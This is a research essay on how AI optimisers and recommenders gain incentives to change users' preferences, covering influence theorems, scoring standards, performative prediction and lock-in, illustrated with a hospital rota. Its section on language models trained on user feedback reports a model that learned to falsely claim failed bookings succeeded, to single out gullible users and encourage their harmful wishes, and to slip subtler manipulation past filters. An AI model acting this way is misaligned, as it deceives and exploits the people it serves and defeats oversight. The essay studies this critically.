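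The comparison depends on treating each word fragment of an answer as a step that could change the reader's mind, which Carroll and colleagues admit is a stretch. If each whole answer is one step, the same training looks more like planning only one step ahead. In either case, the answer can influence the person who scores it.

The same paper compares five other ways of scoring, and each either allows influence that people may not want or tends to rule out useful action.

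### Long horizons

Bob's recommender needed three steps to gain from influencing him, so a shorter planning period would have protected him. The length of the planning period can matter on the ward too. Suppose the hospital asks for preferences every month and the optimiser scores each rota by the latest answers. Giving Ben his Sundays lowers the score by 3 points a month because coverage is worse. Refusing lowers it by 5 points a month for as long as he keeps asking, but he gives up after two months. Over three months, granting his requests loses 9 points and refusing them loses 10, so the optimiser gives him his Sundays. Over a year, granting them loses 36 points and refusing them still loses only 10, so the optimiser refuses.

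Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about cases like this. It applies to models with a finite number of situations, two possible sets of preferences, no element of chance and no way back after the change. Let θ_A be the original preferences and θ_B the altered ones. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average score per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from situation s and preferences θ, with each step scored by current preferences. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

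r̄(π, s′, θ_B) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_A) > ε,

where s₀ is the starting situation, s′ is the situation just after the change, and the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never cause the change. Then current-preference scoring creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough.

Informally, if a person would score higher on average after the change than they ever could without it, an optimiser with a long enough horizon will cause the change. The proof works because causing the change takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of score, while the gain afterwards keeps growing with the horizon and eventually exceeds that loss.

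Real people have more than two possible sets of preferences, and they can change back to earlier ones. Bob can also change back, so the theorem doesn't cover him, but the optimiser still gains by influencing him. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for an incentive to influence people.

### Short horizons are not safe either

A recommender that plans only one step ahead can still do harm, even though it can't gain from anything a person does later. For example, a misleading headline gets more clicks today than honest news does, but it leaves the reader disillusioned and they click less from then on. A one-step optimiser chooses clickbait because its objective doesn't include the later loss. An optimiser with a longer horizon includes that loss and chooses honest news, at least until the last step, when there are no later clicks to lose.

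Lengthening the horizon can therefore replace one kind of influence with another. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a system that plans further ahead could also learn to recommend habit-forming content because doing so raises its long-term reward.

Influence can become optimal at one horizon and stop being optimal at a longer one, so there isn't always a single threshold. In one example by Carroll and colleagues, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but suboptimal with two to five, optimal with six to 15, and suboptimal again from 16. In another of their examples, influence is optimal for every odd horizon and for no even one. That pattern is unlikely in practice, but it shows that neither longer nor shorter horizons are always safer.

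It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, choosing the one it predicts will lead to the most viewing in the rest of the session. Its designers repeatedly retrain its prediction model on the results. Each round improves on the last, and if the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender eventually chooses videos as if it had planned the whole session.

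### Incentives that a training method can reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested a related problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using learning systems far simpler than today's. These systems could change the data they would receive later. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its readers or by making them more predictable. Krueger et al. call the incentive to make readers more predictable "hidden" if the system learns to behave as though that incentive did not exist.

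The researchers built two small tests. In the first, the system has to predict two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. In the second test, the system repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more now but loses a full point at the next step. The researchers set the system to maximise only its present score, so it should always defect. Cooperation would show that it had begun to give up points now to gain more later.

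Standard learning methods nearly always behaved as intended. Systems often failed both tests when population-based training was added, in which many systems learn in parallel and copies of the best-performing 20% periodically replace the worst 20%. Each system still learned only from immediate results, but selection favoured those whose earlier actions had made their present task easier. Q-learning, a simple method, also failed the cooperation test without any such selection, cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time in three runs out of five.

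The objective was the same throughout, so the objective alone is not enough to tell whether a system will exploit its influence on people. Something like population-based training can also happen without software. If a hospital group copied the rota settings of its highest-scoring wards every year, it might favour settings under which nurses had stopped making difficult requests, even if each ward's optimiser planned only a month ahead.

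Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where readers always become more interested in the topic of the top article, and those who like what they see visit more often. They ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers shifted faster. In a typical run, one type of reader dominated after a few hundred steps.

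At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. This suggests that a system has to be fairly good at its task before it can exploit its influence, so testing a weak prototype may give false reassurance.

The researchers tried to solve the problem by moving each system between copies of its environment, so that it would not benefit from changes it had made. This worked well in the two small tests but not on the simulated news site.

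### A penalty for changing users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure such changes before a recommender goes into use, and to penalise them. They represented each user's preferences and each item as a direction in degrees. The closer the two directions were, the more engaging the user found the item. Simulated users started near 130 degrees and drifted towards preferences that the available content made easier to satisfy. The researchers made users' choices less erratic around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could gain by moving users there.

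They scored each recommender by users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. The random recommender served as the do-nothing baseline. They trained the penalised recommenders on all three scores, weighted equally.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-recommender preferences | Sum |
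|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender earned the most engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. It had shifted users' preferences into the same part of the range. The short-term recommender shifted them in the same direction, but less.

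The penalty kept users closer to where they would otherwise have been. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which a company would notice. The penalised recommender's high sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the recommender was trained to maximise it.

A real company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also tested a model that inferred them from 10,000 records of simulated users' choices. When they trained recommenders on this model's predictions, the model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, and the true figure was 3.36. An audit based on such a model might identify the worse system but seriously underestimate how bad it was.

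*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) reports that Evans and Kasirzadeh showed in simulation that a simple recommender learned to polarise users when exposure to opposing views made their opinions more extreme. Some of Sparr's own recommenders earned rewards for shifting users' politics, so they show what a deliberate manipulator might do, not what follows from an ordinary objective.

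More recent simulations use language models as the users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users saw recommendations for only action and horror films. They came to rate those genres higher, mostly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The recommender had fixed content and was not optimising anything, so the test measured only how simulated users respond to exposure. Real viewers might not respond as much.

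### Language models trained on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The users asked for help with a personal problem, a booking, a risky decision or a political question.

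Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When the booking tool failed, the model learned to say the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. It encouraged users tempted by drugs or violence if those users rewarded encouragement. It also agreed with extreme political views.

The researchers then made only some of the users in the therapy conversations easy to exploit. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average satisfaction score would hardly show this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed it. Adding safety data to the training had little effect. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes the trained model learned subtler manipulation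 instead.

These results are good evidence that training can find ways to exploit the people who supply the score, but weaker evidence that it changes what people value. A false report of a booking changes a user's beliefs, and encouraging a wish that someone already has may not change their preferences. The conversations about risky decisions come closest to Bob's case, because the model learned to talk hesitant users into something that would improve their later ratings. In that scenario, however, users who took the harmful action then had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The 2% result also depends on background descriptions written to suggest that some users were gullible or dependent, and models seldom get such clear information about real people.

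### Do toy models prove anything?

A sceptic could say that the researchers built all these results into their models. Carroll and colleagues chose Bob's numbers, Krueger and colleagues made readers like whatever they saw, and the designers of the 2022 recommender rewarded it for moving users. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a study of feedback loops in recommender systems, likewise notes that modelling choices critically shape simulation results, and that the assumptions behind simulations may limit how far their results apply elsewhere.

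Carroll and colleagues reply that their examples are existence proofs. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a way of scoring is always safe, so designers can't assume that scoring by people's initial preferences will leave them unchanged, or that a short horizon removes every incentive to influence them. The experiments also show that learning systems can find these strategies without being told to, at least in simple settings where the strategies are rewarded.

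None of this shows how often such strategies benefit an optimiser in real systems. Suppose the altered Bob earned only 20 points from each exposure instead of 100. Influencing him would then be worthwhile only after 12 steps. If he earned 10 or less, it would never be worthwhile. We can't determine from the model which case applies to a real group of people.

The models also simplify what a preference is. Kanwal and Tran distinguish passing wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who they are, and abstract values, and argue that all of these can change through interaction with AI. In the 2022 recommender study, "preferences" are whatever explains a user's next choice, and Carroll and colleagues concede that this does not capture long-term preferences. A simulated user who moves from 130 degrees to 80 has changed what they click on, but a person who did the same may not have changed their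 values, which matters a great deal for claims about value lock-in.

The models are most useful for deciding what to check in a particular system. The ward's optimiser plans only one month at a time, but the hospital might replace it with a system that learned from years of requests and maximised the score over a year. The hospital would then need to know how quickly nurses stop making requests after refusals, and how much the score rises when they do.

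## Which influences on preferences are legitimate

If the hospital found that a new scheduling system was changing what its nurses wanted, it would still have to decide whether anything was wrong with that. A senior nurse who teaches a trainee to value careful handovers also changes the trainee's preferences, and so does a friend whose good advice persuades her to give up night work.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, some because they wanted to make their own decisions and others because they distrusted the system's biases. An AI can avoid promoting a political party, but a ban on all influence would rule out much that people want. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises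 so that students learn more. The program would be useless if it didn't change the students, and a student may have asked for this influence.

### The same numbers in two stories

Bob, whose recommender could turn him into a conspiracy theorist, was in a normatively ambiguous situation, because no policy was best by both his original and his altered preferences. To put this generally, let V(π, θ) be the expected total score of policy π when the preferences θ judge every step. A situation is ambiguous if no policy π satisfies

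V(π, θ) ≥ V(π′, θ) for every other policy π′ and every reachable θ.

Preferences are "reachable" if the person would have some chance of acquiring them under at least one policy. Two sets of preferences can differ on how good each option is without creating ambiguity, as long as the same policy is best under both.

Most readers will probably trust Bob's original preferences. But Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge energises her, and she then scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. Once energised, she even wants the trainer to nudge her when she is tired in future.

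Many people who side with the original Bob will also side with the energised Diana, even though the system produced her preferences. They would probably also trust the later preferences of a pupil who dislikes maths until a teacher gets her to practise.

Carroll and colleagues rely on their own intuitions here, not on a survey, and they note that Diana may be right to want some peace. Their argument assumes only that the right answers for Bob and Diana differ. A rule based only on the numbers must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

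One could reply that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as whether the videos Bob sees are true. Carroll and colleagues agree that the description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could ever collect everything morally relevant and express it as scores. The reply is still useful for identifying what is missing. The scores record what Bob and Diana want before and after, but not how each came to want it.

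### Standards that compare outcomes

Carroll and colleagues examine five standards besides scoring by current, initial or final preferences. Derek, in the table, is the man who longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

| Standard | Idea | Formula in plain words | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed preferences | Judge by what the person would have come to want without the system | At each step, average the score over the preferences the person would probably have had by then under inaction; add up the steps | Without help Derek would go on wanting to be a poet, so the assistant makes him one |
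| No influence | Leave the development of preferences alone | Maximise the score by current preferences, using only policies under which preferences develop exactly as they would under inaction | The trainer may never get Diana to exercise |
| One step at a time | Remove any gain from changing later preferences | Take the action with the highest immediate score by current preferences | Once Bob believes in conspiracies, the recommender keeps showing him more |
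| Privileged preferences | Trust one set of preferences | Score every step by that set | If the designer trusts Derek's ambition, he becomes an unhappy poet |
| Improvement for every self | Act only if no possible version of the person would object | The total must be at least as high as under inaction, by every reachable set of preferences | Only inaction passes for Diana |

The standard of undisturbed preferences and the ban on influence both assume that a person would develop well enough without the system, which is a poor assumption for anyone who needs help. If Charlie would have kept his unhealthy habits of thought without a therapy chatbot, neither standard gives the chatbot a reason to help him question them.

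A designer can side with the original Bob and the energised Diana, but has to know which set of preferences to trust in each case. Some philosophers have described an ideal judge for this purpose. Roderick Firth's ideal observer is fully informed and impartial. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Nobody can put Diana into such a state and ask her, so the designer has to guess what she would say.

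### A veto for every possible self

The last standard in the table is the most cautious. Carroll and colleagues call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

V(π, θ) ≥ V(do nothing, θ) for every reachable θ.

If several policies pass, they choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better by one set of preferences and at least as good by all the others. They took the idea from game theory, where a deal is individually rational if nobody involved would rather leave it. It compares each set of preferences only with itself, so nobody has to decide whether 100 points mean the same to the original Bob and the altered one.

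Suppose Diana's trainer has three chances to nudge her. Her totals are:

| Nudges | By her tired preferences | By her energised preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −300 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 |
| 2 | −190 | 100 |
| 3 | −300 | 300 |

Each nudge adds 200 points by her energised preferences and takes away 110 by her tired ones. The trainer therefore has to do nothing, although that is the worst possible outcome by her energised preferences. Even nudging her once in a hundred days would be ruled out, because any loss by her tired preferences is enough to rule it out.

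The standard sometimes permits an AI system to influence a person's choice. In another example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can encourage either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they chose, so it is ambiguous which is better. But Taylor now, Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would all agree that staying undecided is worst. The standard therefore permits the system to encourage either career, but does not determine which one.

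In less convenient cases, a programme can fail the standard because of a single reachable set of preferences, even one that nobody has yet. If a more powerful trainer could also turn Diana into someone who despised exercise, the preferences of that possible Diana could rule out a programme that the actual Diana would welcome in any mood. Kanwal and Tran object that the standard would often recommend inaction in real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is conservative, and suggest that if only inaction passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That is good advice for a fitness app, but not for a hospital rota, because the hospital can't run without one.

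A milder version would consult the person at fewer points in time. Carroll and colleagues report that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by their own judgement afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulated person might also approve afterwards, so he asked for approval both before and after the nudge. He also lets people give weight to what they value at other times. Diana could then dislike the nudge while tired and still approve of it overall.

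### Where there has always been a system

Several of these standards depend on the do-nothing baseline, which is hard to define for a ward that has always had a rota. Social media researchers have a similar problem. To measure how much a recommender amplifies some content, they have compared it with a chronological feed, random recommendations, other recommenders and no platform.

The choice of comparison can decide the verdict. Suppose a nurse could either keep her present preferences or get used to working nights, and would score three systems as follows:

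| System | By her present preferences | If she got used to nights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rota | 4 | 6 |
| Last year's software | 6 | 5 |
| New scheduler | 5 | 7 |

The new scheduler is better than the handwritten rota by both sets of preferences, but worse than last year's software by her present ones. A hospital that wanted to install the new scheduler could get a favorable result by choosing the handwritten rota as its "do nothing" policy.

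Earlier systems have also shaped the preferences that a baseline treats as natural. If Ben gave up on free Sundays under the old rota, a new scheduler that leaves his preferences undisturbed also leaves him resigned to working Sundays. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. They would choose the baseline to suit the context, for instance by comparing an educational AI with a human tutor. This is more sensible than comparing it with no teaching, but someone still has to decide whether the baseline should be an excellent tutor or an average one.

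The objection means the hospital can't claim its baseline is neutral, but comparisons can still be useful. The hospital could state which baseline it used and check whether another gives the same answer. If nurses would be worse off under the new scheduler than under either older system, it doesn't matter which of the two counts as doing nothing.

### Two ways to make nights tolerable

Suppose the hospital tells a scheduler to reduce nurses' dislike of night shifts, which averages 8 out of 10. It could improve the shifts by grouping them, guaranteeing two days' rest afterwards and ending last-minute changes. Or it could discourage complaints by lengthening the complaints form, answering each complaint with a soothing message and telling every nurse that her colleagues are coping well. Suppose the average is 4 after six months in either case.

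The hospital could ask nurses how they would feel about working last year's night shifts. If the shifts have improved, most nurses should object, because their standards haven't changed. If the scheduler has only dulled complaints, they are still working the same shifts and may say they don't mind. But some nurses with better shifts may have come to enjoy nights for their own sake, so the hospital would also need a way to judge a real change in preferences.

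One way to judge whether an influence on preferences is legitimate is to ask what people want to want, as Frankfurt's account of autonomy does. Ashton and Franklin argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) that only these preferences about preferences can separate welcome influence from manipulation. A recommender that avoids every unnatural shift in preferences would also avoid shifts its users would welcome. People also care how their preferences change. Someone who wants to enjoy exercise may want to get there through practice rather than flattery.

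Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them so that they could correct mistakes, such as an inference that they love 1970s musicals.

On the ward, nurses would tell the scheduler in advance whether they wanted to mind nights less, and by what means. Most would presumably accept longer rest and refuse soothing messages, so the test distinguishes the two methods well. It works less well if the hospital has spent the past year telling staff that good nurses don't grumble, because some nurses may now sincerely wish to complain less and would consent to the messages. Ashton and Franklin think people's views about their own preferences are more stable than the preferences themselves, but they admit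 that a recommender could try to change those views first, and they leave open how easy that would be.

Nora Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* puts more weight on whether people can control a change in their values while it is happening. Ammann argues that AI systems must neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate value change. In her account, legitimacy depends on how the change comes about, not on whether the new values are good.

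In Ammann's examples, Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, spends weeks listening to it and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love it because she joined a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. They end up with the same taste, so the problem in Elsa's case must lie in how she acquired it. Daniel chose the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so. The case of Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender supplies one video after another, falls somewhere between the two.

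Ammann's account explains particularly well what is wrong with dulling complaints. Complaining is one of the main ways nurses can stop a change they dislike, so a scheduler that discourages it weakens their control over everything else the scheduler does. Better night shifts would count as a legitimate influence if nurses could try them for three months and then go back to the old ones. The account also covers lock-in. A rota that held Ana to her January request after her baby was born would obstruct a legitimate change in her preferences, even without persuading her of anything.

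But legitimacy can't depend only on self-determination, since people take on many good values from parents and colleagues without deciding to. Ammann offers the account as a starting point and suggests testing it on parenting and education. The account would also forbid some changes that most people would welcome. Ammann accepts that it would normally rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, because nobody affected could back out.

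### Intent, secrecy and harm

Lawmakers tend to base rules on whether a system manipulates people, which requires a definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues examine definitions that rely on intent, covertness or harm, and find problems with all of them.

On one definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require consciousness. We can look for intent by changing the consequences of a behaviour and seeing whether the system adapts. For example, a hospital might score its scheduler partly on complaints, and the scheduler might send nurses soothing messages that make them less likely to complain. The hospital could stop counting complaints in the score and retrain the scheduler. If the messages disappeared, the scheduler had probably been sending them to keep complaints down.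 If they continued, they might be an accident of its training. The nurses lose their say in either case, so intent matters more for assigning blame than for protecting them.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on chatbots and European law, suggests inferring intention from the aims of the designers, the product or the user, or from foreseeable effects, as in negligence. The foreseeability test suits the ward better because anyone could foresee that a longer form would reduce complaints, so the hospital could not excuse itself by showing that nobody had told the software to silence the staff.

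Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. On their view, people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, reply that a guilt trip can be manipulative without being hidden. If a message tells a nurse that her exhausted colleagues will have to cover for her if she refuses a night shift, the pressure is open and she still has a choice. An influence people don't notice can also be harmless, as when a hospital improves the lighting on night shifts and nobody realizes why the work feels easier. Disclosure is worth requiring because nurses can't challenge an influence they don't know about, but it is not enough to make the influence legitimate.

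Harm seems the most direct test. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. This definition raises the baseline problem again, and people disagree about what "better off" means. Nurses whose complaints have faded may say they are content while sleeping badly, and whether the scheduler has harmed them depends on how much sleep and contentment count. Harm can also build up from events too small to notice. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of people who stay on a platform longer than they want to. In one evening they may miss only the chance to do the laundry, but the total time lost may come to years. Similarly, a review that checks the ward's messages one at a time could miss the combined effect of a hundred.

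### Limits instead of a ban

Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will influence preferences and propose five limits on how they do it. A system should not set people's immediate wants against their deeper commitments or leave them regretting what happened. It should keep its influence within a fixed budget and avoid making people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences. When it is unsure what people want, it should keep their options open.

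The rule about factual beliefs separates Bob from Diana, which the scores alone could not do. Conspiracy videos make Bob's beliefs less accurate, whereas a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana about anything. On the ward, the rule would forbid falsely telling nurses that their colleagues are coping well, but it would not forbid the longer complaints form, which contains no false statement. The rule about regret might not forbid the form either, since Kanwal and Tran judge regret by the preferences people have at the end, and by then the nurses may have stopped minding the form.

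The influence budget is the most precise of the five. Let Δₜ be the distance at step t between the preferences people would have on average under the system and under the chosen baseline. Kanwal and Tran require that

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step,

where B limits the total and δ is meant to limit the speed of change. The formula doesn't quite do what they intend. Δₜ measures how far apart the preferences are at a given moment, so a system could use up the whole of δ in a single step. A lasting change also counts again at every step. If B is 24 and a good teacher permanently shifts a student's preferences by 4 points, the budget runs out after six steps, while a passing enthusiasm of the same size might use only 4 points. The budget would also treat better night shifts and dulled complaints alike if both moved nurses' preferences by the same distance.

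The rule about keeping options open is more promising for the ward because it would count against a form that made objections harder to raise. Kanwal and Tran's framework leaves open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits. If the hospital sets B and δ itself, it will decide how far it may change what its own staff want.

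## Systems that learn from people they have already influenced

If the hospital let its scheduler learn from nurses' requests every month, each new request would come from someone who had already worked the scheduler's earlier rotas. When Ben left Sunday blank on his request form, the scheduler would give him fewer Sundays off, and he would leave Sunday blank again the next month.

In this loop, a system learns from people, its decisions change what they do or want, and it then learns from the changed people. Recommenders that companies retrain on clicks work this way, and so do language models trained on users' ratings. Even a system that only makes forecasts can produce the loop if someone acts on its forecasts, so the loop doesn't require an objective that rewards changing people's preferences, like the one Bob's recommender had.

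### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome that it is about. *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes two things that a designer might want from a model in this situation. Let L(A, B) be the average error of model B on data from people who live under model A. A model θ is performatively stable if

L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ, θ′) for every other model θ′,

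and performatively optimal if

L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ′, θ′) for every other model θ′.

A stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is measured after people have reacted to it. If people didn't react, the two would be the same.

Suppose a scheduling system predicts whether nurses will ask for a Sunday off, and keeps Sundays free only if it predicts requests. Nurses who never see a free Sunday mostly stop asking.

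| Forecast in use | Nurses who then ask | Error of "will not ask" | Error of "will ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will not ask" | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| "Will ask" | 95% | 95% | 5% |

A scheduler that starts with the forecast "will not ask" is wrong for 30% of nurses. In the scheduler's own data, "will ask" appears to be wrong for 70%, so retraining keeps "will not ask". Yet "will ask" would be wrong for only 5% once nurses had got used to free Sundays. Retraining preserves either forecast, so the scheduler keeps whichever one it started with.

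*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) uses constructed examples to show that the gap between a stable model and an optimal one can be arbitrarily large. In one example, methods that search for a stable model end up at the model with the highest error.

An ordinary audit may not reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a predictor as stable if the data it helps produce cannot show that it is suboptimal. It also proves that a predictor is close to stable if its forecasts match the outcomes they bring about, on average and across enough different groups. If a scheduler predicted that each nurse had a 30% chance of asking and refused on that basis, and 30% then asked, it would look perfectly calibrated. The hospital could find out about the 95% only by offering some nurses free Sundays against the scheduler's advice.

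A performatively optimal forecast isn't necessarily good for the nurses, either. If refusals stopped all but 2% of them from asking, "will not ask" would be wrong about only 2% and would become the optimal forecast. Accuracy would then be highest where the most nurses had given up, so a hospital that cares about what nurses want needs some standard besides accuracy.

### Counting the same evidence twice

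*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu and colleagues, applies the idea of a loop to language models. It suggests that a model learns people's beliefs, repeats them back with an air of authority, and then learns the strengthened beliefs as if they were new evidence.

Their formal model has one AI and a group of people, all estimating an unknown number. Each person makes a new, noisy measurement at every step and combines it with what the AI reports. The AI forms its estimate from what people tell it, and the people don't talk to each other.

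Suppose Ana counts the patients on one night shift, gets 12, and tells an assistant that night shifts have about 12 patients. The assistant later repeats this figure to her. She takes this as a second source and becomes more confident, though she has only heard her own count again. She tells the assistant she is more confident, and it becomes more confident too.

The threshold follows from tracking confidence around the loop. Qiu and colleagues measure confidence by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate. Anyone who hears another's belief multiplies that belief's precision by a trust level and adds the result to their own. A trust level of 0 means ignoring the other party, and 1 means trusting them as much as oneself. Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each person, λ₂ each person's trust in the AI, and n the number of people. If each person has precision q, the AI gains nλ₁q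 from them, and each person gets back nλ₁λ₂q. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies the precision passed along by nλ₁λ₂.

If nλ₁λ₂ is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and new measurements eventually outweigh the echoes. If it is above 1, echoes of the earliest, noisiest measurements grow exponentially, while new measurements accumulate only at a steady rate and never outweigh them. The group then has no chance of converging on the true number, according to the theorem. With 100 people, the threshold is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so trust of just over 0.1 on each side is enough to prevent convergence. In all 15 simulated runs with nλ₁λ₂ at 1.1, the group settled on a false number, while at 0.9 it approached the true one.

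By the same formula, an AI with a million users would need trust of only 0.001 on each side for lock-in to occur. Qiu and colleagues warn against inferring that lock-in is almost inevitable for any popular assistant, because people tend to give others less weight as a group grows. Whether lock-in occurs depends on how quickly trust shrinks. If the AI gave each of n people a weight of 1/n, the n would cancel out, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves, which is a much more demanding condition than trust of 0.1.

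The model also assumes that nobody notices the assistant is repeating what it learned from its users. A nurse who knew that the assistant was repeating the ward's own estimates would discount them. Assistants also learn from sources other than their users, and people check facts. Qiu and colleagues leave open how strongly these factors would counteract the feedback loop.

The theorem's biggest limitation for value lock-in is that it is about a fact. A group can be confidently wrong about the number of patients because there is a true number, but there is no comparable number for how much a free Sunday should count against a fully staffed ward. Nurses might still become more certain of a moral view because an assistant repeated it back to them, but the theorem doesn't establish this, since people don't usually reach their values by averaging noisy measurements.

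### Simulated believers and real chats

The same researchers ran another simulation that was more directly about values. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. The four topics were whether public discourse had become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, how harmful a US Supreme Court ruling on political spending had been, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring. In each round, the same model also played an authority that read everyone's opinion and announced a combined view. The simulated people then revised their opinions based on how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority.

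Another model rated each opinion from 0 to 1, with 0 and 1 as opposite extremes. On all four topics, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, they were initially split into two opposed camps, averaging near 0.5, and ended around 0.9. The pattern held across eight runs.

This shows that the loop can produce agreement in opinions expressed in ordinary language. But one language model played all the people and the authority, and its own leanings could account for some of the convergence. The tendency to shift toward hedged, moderate statements also varied with the language model used. The simulated people had no new experiences to draw on, whereas a nurse who hears every month that night shifts are fine still works those shifts and can judge from experience.

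Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analyzing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the ends of the branches and broad topics near the trunk. Their main measure of diversity is the typical size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. A larger size means the users' messages are more diverse. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

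Over time, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, and both changes were statistically significant. The diversity of all concepts together fell for both models. The increase for GPT-3.5-turbo would be hard to explain if talking to language models generally narrowed what people think about. Qiu and colleagues considered whether users had moved specialised work from one model to the other, but concluded that this wouldn't explain the difference between the models on value-laden concepts.

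They also checked whether the trend changed direction when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend at the switch suggests that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could test. They then looked at the heaviest 1% of users individually, controlling for language, conversation length and other differences. All six estimates pointed to lower diversity after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. The estimate for the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

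I think the bends are the most interesting finding, but they don't show that the loop caused them. A new version may have learned from more recent users, as the hypothesis requires, but people may also bring it a narrower range of work because it is better at some tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Topic diversity is also an imperfect sign of value diversity, since someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion may be as religious as before. The data come from GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4, which are several generations behind the assistants people use now.

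### Feeds change what people watch more easily than what they think

Social media feeds are better suited to experiments, because researchers can assign people to different feeds at random. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a website built to resemble YouTube. In three of the experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the recommendations were evenly split.

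The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12 points. Choosing at random from the slanted lists would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so people may have been responding mainly to which videos were offered.

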